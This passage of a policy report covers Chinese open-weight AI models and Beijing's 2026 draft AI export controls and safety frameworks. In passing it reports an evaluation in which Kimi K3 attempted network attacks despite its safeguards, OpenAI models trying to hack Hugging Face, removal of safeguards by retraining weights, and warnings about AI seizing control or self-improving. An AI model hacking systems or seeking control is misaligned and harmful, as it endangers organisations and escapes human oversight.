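The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, poorly defended company on its own, if someone gave it access to the network and told it to. Real companies would be harder to attack, since the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The results are preliminary because Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited the tests the institutes could run.

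The comparison probably understates the danger from Kimi K3 relative to American models. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and anyone with the weights can retrain the model to remove them. A criminal might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a much stronger American model that refuses.

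Open weights can also help defenders. Soon after Xi's speech, OpenAI models tried to hack into Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to defend itself after a closed American model refused to help. Kristy Loke, a researcher on China's AI governance, recounts the episode in the report by Graylin and colleagues on the Shanghai conference, and takes it as evidence that the two countries' AI industries are not simply opponents.

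### How far behind

By December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best public American ones in general ability. The researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) from Artificial Analysis's scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. The gap in cybersecurity was larger, at six to seven months, according to the research group Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). But the British institute found in July that open models had gained on closed ones in hacking during the year, Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465*.

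Both estimates depend on the choice of models and tests. Raschka compared Kimi only with publicly available models, which excludes the American models that companies keep to themselves. GLM-5.3 can beat Mythos 5 on CyberGym and still be worse at hacking, because reasoning well about one flaw is easier than carrying out a long attack. In June, Zhou Hongyi estimated the gap at 20 to 30 percent in basic ability, which has no obvious equivalent in months. Washington probably cared more about the trend than the exact gap, since Chinese companies were catching up and giving their models away.

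### Distillation and the threat of sanctions

American companies preferred to attribute this progress to distillation of their models rather than to Chinese skill. Early in 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using large networks of accounts to distill its models on an industrial scale (OECD, *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms*, 2026). Amodei later made a similar accusation against Alibaba's Qwen team. *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* describes how many Chinese readers dismissed the first charges as hypocritical politics. Anthropic had already angered them in September 2025 by restricting Chinese-controlled companies' access to its services.

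The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does well in general but much worse at hacking. That is possible, since a laboratory can only copy the answers the other model gives, and American models refuse many requests about hacking. But a company that simply trained its model for programming and had no interest in attacks might get the same pattern. Distillation also can't account for all of the progress, because it doesn't supply the chips or the engineering needed to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

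In July, after Kimi K3's release, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions on developers found to have stolen intellectual property. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that it would take "all necessary measures". On 22 June, after the Pentagon added Alibaba and the carmaker BYD to a list of companies it links to the Chinese military, the ministry had already barred exports of goods with military uses to ten American entities. The government also announced public procurement measures against 46 American companies, according to MOFCOM (2026).

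Retaliating against Anthropic would be harder, because the company does no business in China that Beijing could take away. Officials were nevertheless preparing options in August, including sanctions and adding the company to a list of restricted entities. The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons* reports that officials had no immediate plans to use these options and wanted a friendly atmosphere before Xi's visit to the United States on 24 September. The American threat therefore had a limited effect, leading Chinese officials to draft countermeasures but hold off on using them because of the summit.

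Americans were divided too. President Trump was considering tighter controls on AI but worried that they might leave the United States "second to China". Some in Washington feared that American companies would come to depend on cheap Chinese models. Semafor quotes Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, who thinks that the safety of users' data depends on who runs the server, not on who made the model. Her point answers the fear of spying fairly well, but it doesn't address the risk from hackers, who could run the model on their own servers.

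### From an action plan to an organisation

Xi's speech in Shanghai built on the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the Chinese foreign ministry issued on 26 July 2025, in the same week as President Trump's AI Action Plan. The Chinese plan supports work through the United Nations, AI infrastructure in developing countries, a global platform for sharing data, and open source. It also calls for AI to be secure and controllable, but does not explain how a model can be both open and controllable.

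Graham Webster, who edits the DigiChina translation project at Stanford University, thought the plan's timing was probably a coincidence (Hendrix, 2025, *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan*). But Chinese officials don't always call such documents "action plans", and he wondered whether they had chosen the name because they knew an American one was coming. The plan committed China to nothing specific, and no other government signed it.

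On 16 July 2026, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan reportedly joined, but no major Western democracy did. The next day Xi spoke at the World AI Conference for the first time in its nine-year history. He promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, and cooperation centres with the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

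Offering a thousand training places a year across the developing world would cost China little. The commercial benefit could be much larger, since a government whose engineers learn on Chinese models may later buy Chinese cloud services and chips. Tan (2026), in *China wants the world to use its AI*, reports that China's exports of computing equipment were already 53 percent higher in June than a year earlier.

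Western observers disagree about whether the organisation is a rival to the United Nations, which had held its first global meeting on AI governance in Geneva ten days earlier. Graylin thinks that Beijing wants a body in which it can set standards, but that the organisation's work, mostly training and access to computing, is close to what the UN proposes. He therefore favours taking part over a boycott. Chen Zhimin of Fudan University, writing in the *People's Daily*, presents the organisation as a supplement to the UN, although the title of his essay, *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径* (2026), refers to China leading global AI governance.

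### Xi's four points

Chen's essay quotes the four points of the speech. Xi called for openness that benefits everyone and drives innovation, awareness of risk so that AI stays safe and controllable, respect between civilisations, and better global governance. Under the first point, he said countries should encourage open source and cooperation. Under the second, he said AI should remain under human control at all times, and near the end of the speech he asked for better measures against loss of control. He also urged countries to oppose stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting one's own security above that of others.

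The last of these was almost certainly aimed at the United States, two and a half weeks after Washington lifted its controls on Fable and Mythos. But Beijing had complained about American chip controls for years, so Xi would probably have included such a line even without Mythos. Much of the passage on risk is also older. Xi listed laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, as he had at the Politburo's study session in April 2025, a year before Anthropic's announcement.

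Two contributors to the same report returned from Shanghai with different views of how seriously to take Xi's remarks on loss of control. Paul Triolo considers them groundbreaking. A leading safety researcher joked to colleagues at the conference that he could have written them himself. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators told him that safety still meant controlling information, and he found that laboratories gave loss of control almost no priority. Both accounts could be accurate if Xi was setting a direction that regulators and companies had not yet followed. Officials who worry about loss of control can now quote him when they ask for rules.

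### Whether Beijing will keep allowing open weights

In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) disagrees with observers who took Xi's line on open source as proof that China had committed itself to open weights whatever the risk. The phrase Xi used dates from the 2017 plan, before the debate over open weights, and Xi's second point was about control. Webster thinks Beijing wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them. He adds that the government could stop any Chinese company from publishing weights. Officials therefore did not consider the release of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4 an unacceptable risk.

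They had good reasons to allow it. Open models spread Chinese technology abroad, attract investors and talent to start-ups, and put pressure on American companies' prices. They also suit laboratories that are short of chips, because other companies can run the models for customers while the laboratories use their own chips for training.

Webster thinks concern about dissidents is unlikely to change officials' minds. A model on a private computer may answer forbidden questions, but anyone who wants to reach millions of Chinese people must still use platforms that check identities and monitor posts. He thinks concern about hacking is more likely to change their minds, especially if a Chinese model matched Mythos and someone used it in a disaster for which the world blamed China. Even then, he expects officials to ask who has the skill and money to use such a model, and whether it would make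 China much more vulnerable than it already is. A demonstration that a model could help create a new pathogen might also frighten the leadership, but officials could require companies to remove dangerous knowledge from training data and still let them publish the weights.

Chinese experts told Webster that Beijing can also be patient because American models are ahead. Americans should run into new dangers first, giving China time to stop its own releases. This reasoning is sensible, but it weakens as the gap shrinks. Webster assumed a lead of roughly six months. A three-month lead would leave Beijing little time to notice a problem, agree on a response and get it to the companies. It helps that the gap is longer in hacking, the danger officials worry about most. But the argument also depends on American companies disclosing what went wrong, which they may prefer not to do.

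Other researchers expect tighter rules sooner. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told Shen that, as open models become nearly as risky as Mythos, China may decide, as the United States did, that they are too dangerous to release. His argument has become stronger as the models have improved, but it assumes that Beijing weighs the risks much as Washington does. Webster doubts this, and suspects that foreigners keep predicting a clampdown because they expect Chinese leaders to think like cautious safety researchers. Loke thinks a blanket ban is unlikely and expects something closer to the rules for chatbots, with levels of risk, tests before release and monitoring afterwards.

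Companies may also close their models for business reasons. Earlier in 2026 Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, probably to draw customers to its large cloud business. With Qwen 3.8 it published the weights of its top models again, but asked for a share of the revenue from outside companies that run them. Foreigners can therefore easily mistake a Chinese company's commercial decision to withhold a model for an order from Beijing.

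The heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin in July that the government was not pressing them to close their models. About ten days before the conference, Reuters had reported that officials were discussing limits on foreign access with some of the industry's biggest companies. Graylin sees three possible explanations for the difference: the laboratory heads did not yet know, officials disagreed among themselves, or the limits under discussion were narrower than an end to open weights.

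## July to November 2026: China drafts export controls on its own AI

In July, laboratory heads told Graylin that nobody was pressing them to close their models, and they turned out to be mostly right. On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies, including the country's largest models, to its list of controlled exports. Under the draft, companies could still publish weights and sell API access. The tighter limits would apply to selling the technology itself or moving it abroad, which a start-up called Manus had tried to do the year before.

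### The Manus affair

Manus makes an AI agent, software that carries out multi-step tasks instead of only answering questions. It attracted wide attention in the spring of 2025. That summer the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, and in December Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion and build the agent into its own products. Within two weeks several Chinese ministries had opened an investigation. In April 2026 the NDRC's foreign investment review office prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it was independent again.

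Rong Zhihui (2026) writes in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the magazine South Reviews, that the Manus affair played an important part in turning Beijing's control of AI exports into a formal system. Researchers at Fudan University mockingly called what Manus did, in rough translation, "going abroad by taking a bath". The name refers to a company developing its technology in China, setting up a shell company in Singapore and selling the package to a large American company.

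Beijing succeeded in stopping Manus's sale to Meta, but it acted late. By the time the NDRC ruled on the sale, Manus's engineers had been in Singapore for months and Meta had announced its plans. The parties took about four more months to end the deal. A licence requirement would have let officials intervene earlier, when the technology first left China.

Two new sets of rules cover that gap. The State Council's rules on outbound investment took effect on 1 July 2026. Rong describes them as governing conduct, meaning where a company's people and shares go, and the export catalogue as defining which technologies the state wants to keep. A founder who tried to repeat Manus's move might now have to satisfy one set of officials about the company and another about its software.

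### From closed-door talks to a draft

Reuters reported on 8 July that MOFCOM had been discussing limits on foreign access to Chinese models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* noted that nothing had been decided, but advised anyone building on a Chinese open model to have a backup provider. On the Trivium China Podcast, Andrew Polk and Kendra Schaefer discussed how Beijing was trying to balance the competitiveness of Chinese models against security risks, while Washington was moving to restrict the same models on the US side.

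Officials had started earlier than these reports suggested. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, says the work began in the first half of the year. The ministries consulted research institutes, industry bodies and leading companies. Two Beijing lawyers who took part, Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei of the firm Dacheng, compared the October text with a version from a few months before. They found that officials had repeatedly adjusted the AI entries to keep up with the industry and had accepted many of the companies' suggestions.

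The talks that Reuters described were probably part of this consultation. If so, the policy became milder during drafting, since the sources in July spoke of limiting foreign access and the October draft mostly doesn't restrict it. The chatbot rules became milder in a similar way in 2023. But the July sources may instead have heard about the toughest option and mistaken it for the likely one. An account tied to state media also has reason to present the drafting as orderly and consultative.

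### Forty technologies on two lists

The ministries want to revise the catalogue they used in 2020 to cover TikTok's recommendation algorithm. According to a translators' note to MOFCOM and MOST's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), the catalogue bans all exports of the technologies on one list and requires government permission to export those on a second, much longer list. The last revision, in July 2025, added methods for making lithium-ion batteries. The translators took this as a sign that China was confident of leading the world in these methods.

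The new draft is MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement 48, issued jointly with the science ministry. It would add 40 technologies: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The ministries would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for 26. The main AI entries, as Rong, Yuyuan Tantian and the commerce ministry describe them, are these:

| Field | Export banned | Licence required |
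| --- | --- | --- |
| Large models | Models trained on "core data" and then offered as a service | Models trained on "important data"; core technology of models that pass a test of size, compute or ranking |
| Agents | High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, the defence industry or core government work | Other agents above set thresholds |
| Cyber tools | AI that generates and mutates malicious code | AI that helps to find software flaws |
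| Chips | | Advanced designs for AI processors, flash and memory, for example at 14 nanometres or finer |
| Computing clusters | | Methods for connecting and managing clusters of 10,000 or more AI chips |

"Core data" and "important data" are categories in Chinese data-security law, and core data is the more sensitive. A model trained on important data would need a licence regardless of its size, while a large model trained on ordinary web pages might not need one.

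The entries on cyber tools come closest to the abilities that made Mythos alarming. The security company 360 would presumably need a licence to transfer its flaw-finding tool, Tulongfeng, abroad. Rong thinks the threshold for chips is rather low, and expects it to stop Huawei's chip division, Cambricon and the memory maker CXMT from freely selling their designs. They could still export finished chips. A Chinese company would need a licence to supply a complete 10,000-chip data centre to a customer in the Middle East or Southeast Asia.

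### The thresholds for models and agents

A large model's core technology needs a licence if the model was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP of compute, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten models. "Core technology" presumably covers a model's weights and the unpublished methods behind them.

The first two conditions are fixed numbers, but the third depends on a model's ranking, which can change whenever somebody releases a better one. A company could sign a contract in March to install its twelfth-ranked model abroad, then find in April that an update has moved it into the top ten. Another company's model could drop to eleventh and escape control without any change in what it can do. Rankings also differ from one another. Yuyuan Tantian praises the thresholds for sparing companies from guessing what regulators want, but the ranking does this less well than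 the parameter count.

The conditions for agents are more elaborate. Under the first set that Rong describes, meeting any one of these would be enough:

| Ability | Threshold |
| --- | --- |
| Planning | Breaks a task into a chain of at least 20 steps, with 80 percent accuracy in dividing it and 90 percent success on the steps |
| Teamwork | Runs at least 60 agents together, in no more than twice the time one agent takes, with 85 percent consistency |
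| Use of tools | Handles at least 200 outside tools, choosing the right one 90 percent of the time and combining three or more with 90 percent success |

A second set of criteria covers agents that make fast decisions in changing situations. To be covered, an agent would have to plan at least 20 steps ahead or work with at least 10 others, control at least 10 units with a delay of no more than 200 milliseconds, and beat 90 percent of human players on standard game tests. Rong regards this as a military category, although it may also cover the software behind game-playing systems from Tencent and NetEase. The games themselves could still be exported freely.

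These numbers depend heavily on the tasks an agent attempts. Nearly any good agent can plan a 20-step holiday with 90 percent success on the steps, but the same agent may fail at a 20-step repair of a large program. Without a standard set of tasks, two honest companies could measure similar agents and reach opposite conclusions. Rong thinks the productivity agents from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu are the most likely to qualify.

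### Exports that escape the licence

The commerce ministry's spokesperson explained the exemptions in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), an official question-and-answer text published with the draft. The deciding question is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, a closed model, shows how this would work in practice if it falls in the restricted class:

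| What Baidu does | Treatment under the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Serves foreign users through an API, app or website | No licence |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | No licence |
| Installs the model abroad on its own cloud | Licence, which it should get automatically |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Licence, after an ordinary application |

These cases seem to differ in whether Baidu keeps control of the model, which it loses only when the full weights are on a customer's machines. The exemption for APIs still leaves a gap, because a foreign competitor could use an API to distill a restricted model. Chinese officials almost certainly know this, since American companies often accuse Chinese ones of distilling their models.

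Automatic licences would also cover open-source releases of AI technology, computing centres that Chinese companies build and run for themselves abroad, chip manufacturing at foreign plants, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards. The spokesperson called this *jibao jichu*, roughly "file and ship". The controls would not apply to technology that its owners have already published as open source or in academic papers. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization would get extra help with transfers for training and shared projects.

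### Classifying three models

Rong puts Kimi K3 and ERNIE 5.0 above 2 trillion parameters and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion. These figures agree with Zhou Li's for K3 and V4 Pro.

| Model | Parameters | Condition it meets | Weights published | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Size, and ranking when it came out | Yes | Published weights exempt |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | Ranking, by Rong's account | Yes | Published weights exempt |
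| ERNIE 5.0 | Over 2 trillion | Size | No | Licence needed to install it on others' servers abroad |

So the model that few foreigners talk about would need a licence, but the two that worried Washington would not. Moonshot and DeepSeek would probably still need permission to sell unpublished training methods to a foreign company, because publishing a model's weights doesn't put the methods in the public domain.

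None of these results depends on training compute, which is harder for outsiders to establish. The usual estimate is:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of text. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make a prediction, and about four are used to work backwards and correct the errors. Zhou Li puts K3's active parameters at about 104 billion, which gives about 624 billion operations per token. At that rate, 10^26 operations would be enough to train on about 160 trillion tokens.

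DeepSeek trained V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. That took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold. At V3's efficiency, a run that reached the threshold would take about 85 million hours of H800 time, or four months on 30,000 chips. V4 Pro, with about 49 billion active parameters, would need about 340 trillion tokens to reach it. Chinese companies short of chips have favoured models with very many parameters but few active ones, so their models will probably reach the limit of 2 trillion parameters well before the compute limit.

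The formula gives only a rough estimate. It leaves out the extra computation that long texts require, and it doesn't fit reinforcement learning well, because much of the computing power in that kind of training goes to generating attempts at problems. It also excludes failed runs and the computing power used to produce artificial training data, so whether a company crosses 10^26 may depend on what the final rules require it to count. Using the wrong parameter count makes an even bigger difference. With K3's full 2.8 trillion parameters, the formula would put the model over the threshold after only 6 trillion tokens.

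### A model that its owner plans to publish

Suppose Moonshot wants to openly release the weights of a successor to K3. The exemption for published technology wouldn't apply, because the weights aren't in the public domain until they are released. Publishing them would itself be an export, and the spokesperson listed open-source release among the exports that get automatic licences. Moonshot would therefore have to file before releasing the weights, but could expect permission almost at once.

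Officials would accept every filing, but the requirement would give them notice before a powerful model left the country. If a filing described a model that was dangerously good at hacking, an official could at least call the company. Automatic licences apply only to the restricted list, so a model on the banned list, such as one trained on core data, presumably could not be released as open source. Moving an entry from one list to the other would require another revision of the catalogue, which the ministry promises to adjust as technology changes.

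Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the flow of models, but isn't doing so now. The draft also supports one of Graylin's explanations for what he heard in July, that the limits under discussion stopped short of ending open weights.

### Registration has already begun

Most of Announcement 48 is only a proposal, but a registration requirement took effect on the day of publication. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, anyone exporting one of the 40 technologies must first register on a MOFCOM website. The requirement covers transferring ownership abroad, licensing the technology for use abroad, and any change that puts a foreigner in control of the technology's owner. The ministry can add other cases by notice. Companies must also register exports they had started but not completed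 by 16 October. They have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

The rule on changes of control almost describes Meta's purchase of Manus, except that Manus was already based in Singapore by then. If the rule had existed in the summer of 2025, Manus would probably have had to register its move there, as long as its agent met the thresholds. Registration alone wouldn't have stopped the move, but officials would have known about it months before Meta made an offer.

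Companies have to name the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology, its use and the expected price. These requirements suit a contract with one foreign customer much better than an open release, since a laboratory that publishes its weights can't name everyone who will download them.

Within a week, at least two laboratories, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to Yuyuan Tantian. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) translates the report as saying that the companies "obtained" these rights, which makes registration sound like approval. In the original Chinese, the companies only did the paperwork and then released and licensed their technology. Neither company had commented. Quick registrations by two famous companies are what one would expect if officials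 wanted to calm the market, and they don't show how a less prominent applicant would fare.

### Why Beijing wanted the controls

American controls are an obvious model for the draft. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) presents it as China's answer to the chip rule of October 2022, and the spokesperson said that China was following international practice, since every major economy already controlled such exports. The best evidence of borrowing is the figure of 10^26. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used it to decide which training runs companies had to report. His administration used it again in January 2025, in a framework that required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models and exempted published ones. President Trump's officials dropped that framework in May 2025, but the Chinese drafters certainly knew it, because Yuyuan Tantian criticises it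 at some length. They also had a choice of figures, since the European Union's AI Act uses 10^25.

The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a much worse match, because it stopped foreigners from using the models at all, whereas the Chinese draft allows use and controls transfer. The timing is also weak support for the theory. Only the last two and a half weeks of the first half of 2026 came after 12 June, so the drafting had probably begun before Washington acted. Chinese trade officials did track the order. *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin from a Shenzhen government centre, listed it on 22 June and its withdrawal on 6 July. But the bulletin covers a wide range of trade measures, and the June issue also includes toy drones and the Gulf states' rules on jam, so the listing shows only that officials knew of the order. The order may have made officials hurry, or made restrictions easier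 to defend to colleagues who worried about China's reputation for openness.

Yuyuan Tantian insists that China's approach differs from America's because Washington sorts buyers by country and alliance, while Beijing applies the same technical criteria to everyone. The thresholds do apply to everyone equally, but the promise of easier transfers for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization favours a group of countries that includes Russia and no major Western democracy.

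Another possible motive is bargaining power. The draft came out three weeks after Xi's visit to Washington, where the two governments had agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion worth of goods and start talks on AI. In August, Chinese officials had held back countermeasures against American AI companies because of the upcoming visit. By mid-October they had less reason to wait. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) quotes the trade specialist Wendy Cutler, who thought the draft showed how fragile the truce was and warned that Washington might retaliate. Rong describes the list as leverage for China in negotiations over AI governance. Five days after the draft appeared, the commerce ministry said it firmly opposed American sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

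The ministry denies that the controls are aimed at any particular country. The draft exempts what Americans would miss most, cheap APIs and downloadable models, so its force as a threat comes mainly from uncertainty about what the ministries might do next. Bargaining may explain when the draft was published better than what it contains.

The ministry's first explanation is that it wants to prevent misuse. The spokesperson warned that AI-written malicious code could be used against critical infrastructure and defence systems, and could harm everyone if terrorists or criminals got hold of it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, also mentions Beijing's worries about Mythos. Fear of misuse explains the ban on malicious code and the licence for flaw-finding tools well. It can't explain the test for large models, because a top-ten ranking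 measures general ability and because the draft gives its easiest terms to open release, the only form of export that nobody can reverse. If misuse had been the main concern, the ministries would presumably have treated publishing K3 more strictly than installing ERNIE 5.0 on a foreign bank's servers.

Yuyuan Tantian replies that open release makes models safer. Testing a model for dangers costs far less than training it, so once the weights are public, researchers and governments everywhere can look for problems and build protective tools. The argument has some force for flaws that a developer can fix in the next version, but it doesn't address copies that criminals have already downloaded.

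The desire to keep companies and know-how in China explains more of the draft than any other motive. It accounts for the rule on foreign control, the entries on chip design and the thresholds for agents, the kind of product that Manus makes. It also fits the solar entries, which have nothing to do with Mythos and resemble the battery controls of 2025, when the ministries also restricted technology in which China was ahead. It explains the generous treatment of open weights too, since a laboratory that publishes a model keeps its engineers, methods and ownership in China. The catalogue can't stop an engineer from taking a job abroad, so Beijing relies on the travel limits that began with DeepSeek to do that.

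Under this explanation, foreign perceptions also mattered in the case of Manus. Chinese regulators had shown little public concern about Manus's move to Singapore until Meta offered to buy the company for $2 billion. They learned what the technology was worth from an American offer, much as they had learned DeepSeek's value from the fall in Nvidia's shares.

### Comments and the wait for a final list

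Lawyers and consultants mostly worried about how much the registration requirement covered. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics told The National that it would take time to assess such a broad announcement, and stressed that registration applied immediately, even to exports already under way. He added that controlled technologies are usually not banned. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer, said registration could affect cross-border investments, patent deals and company takeovers, especially in biopharmaceuticals. Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei wanted clearer instructions on procedure.

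Views of the commercial effects differed for Chinese and foreign companies. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) emphasised that Chinese AI companies expanding abroad would face more clearly defined limits. China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026), written for foreign businesses, focused on concerns about their access to important Chinese technologies. Little had changed by then for most users of Chinese models, because APIs and published weights were both exempt.

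The public could comment until 15 November. The ministries set no date for the final catalogue, and registration continues until it takes effect. They put the battery technologies out for comment in January 2025 and added them to the catalogue that July. At that pace, the AI controls would become final in spring 2027.

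## September to December 2026: American calls to slow down and Beijing's response

On 12 September 2026, a month before the export draft, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down. China's foreign ministry dismissed it as fearmongering on 14 September. That same day, a committee under the CAC, China's internet regulator, published guidance warning that AI had begun to improve itself and might get beyond human control. Chinese officials had been adopting such arguments since 2023, often from foreign sources, and they continued to do so while dismissing Amodei's essay.

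### How the idea reached officials

Some Chinese scientists thought about the dangers of advanced AI well before their government did. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote about superhuman machines as early as 2015, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* ChatGPT started a wider debate. In Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in Beijing, dates the real start of Chinese discussion of frontier safety to 2023. That year, the government advisers Andrew Yao and Xue Lan joined Western scientists in warning of human extinction.

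Official language was vaguer. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), Xi's proposal for governing AI, published by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), referred to "unpredictable risks" and asked countries to give equal weight to development and security. An analyst told the China Media Project that by the summer of 2024 the leaders had stopped treating AI as mainly a matter of public opinion that they could leave to the CAC, and now saw it as a question of national power. This helped the worried scientists because more senior people were listening, but those people would judge any warning partly by its effect on China's position against the United States.

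The scientists and advisers gained an institution in February 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call its founding a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI. Its members include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Huang's academy and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank that also tests models. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* attributes the association's loose structure to political pragmatism, because it let the government promote several competing institutions without choosing a winner, but the structure also left the association with limited resources.

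Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the World AI Cooperation Organization would soon replace the association as China's main vehicle for AI safety abroad. That may well happen in diplomacy, but the new organisation mostly offers training and access to computing, so bodies such as CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory still test models.

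China had an institution, but that did not make catastrophic risk a priority. In 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that China cared about the same safety risks as his company. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) urged caution about this belief, and a report from around the end of that year by a major state-affiliated Chinese think tank supports that caution. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, the think tank acknowledged that AGI might escape human control, but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely to happen soon.

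### Three versions of a safety framework

TC260, the standards committee that wrote the tests for chatbots, has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, during China's annual cybersecurity week. The drafters work under the CAC's guidance and present it as carrying out Xi's 2023 initiative. Loss of control has become more prominent with each version.

| Version | Date | What it adds on loss of control |
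| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | Lists a future risk that AI will acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people |
| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | Makes preventing loss of control one of the governing principles; introduces grades of risk |
| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | Treats self-improving AI as a trend that has already begun; adds a framework for managing the risks of agents |

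TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) lists AI seizing control as one of many ethical risks. The passage is still striking coming from a Chinese standards committee, and its wording closely follows Western discussions of power-seeking AI. A year later, in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern in version 2.0 about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, attributes most of the changes to a finer classification of risks and the new principles for grading them.

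TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) went further in its preface. It said that AI already showed a self-accelerating trend, in which algorithms learn and optimise on their own and recursively improve themselves, and that it was necessary to watch whether the speed and direction of this progress would exceed what people can foresee and control. As late as February, Chinese laboratories doing such work had not called it recursive self-improvement, but the term now appeared in a document written under the regulator's guidance.

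Much of version 3.0 is about more immediate problems. The annex on agents alone takes up nine of the Chinese text's 48 pages. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained why in a state television interview reproduced in Hangzhou Net's *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Since late 2025, Wen said, models had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so what an agent does online can now have physical effects.

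The framework is non-binding guidance, but Wen expects companies to follow it because regulators can use it as a yardstick and customers may trust a company that complies. The testing this depends on still has gaps. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, says regular professional testing is still needed for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. None of these has much to do with self-improving models. In their section on principles, the drafters also call promoting innovation the first priority.

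Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework came out two days after Amodei's essay, but it can't have been a response. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists research institutes, companies and two CAC-linked bodies among those who prepared it. The preparation must have taken months, and the publication date follows the yearly schedule.

### The proposal to pace the frontier

Amodei's slogan was "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke calls the phrase "incredibly hollow" in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports Amodei's warning that, without an agreement among researchers to slow down, large groups of AI agents might be able to seize control of the internet within a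 year, and perhaps within six months. He acknowledged that slowing down worldwide would require China's cooperation.

In the same essay he argued for keeping China behind in AI, because he thought a Chinese lead would put the United States and the world in grave danger. He asked Washington not to sell China advanced chips or the equipment to make them. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted action against chip smuggling and against remote access to data centres outside China. Chinese laboratories were doing much of their frontier training in such data centres that summer.

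The Global Times published an editorial the next day that treated the essay as a veiled attempt to hold China back, and state media accused Amodei of following a Cold War playbook. On 14 September foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together. President Trump was also unreceptive to the proposal. On 13 September he played down calls for his government to intervene, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that America was ahead of China.

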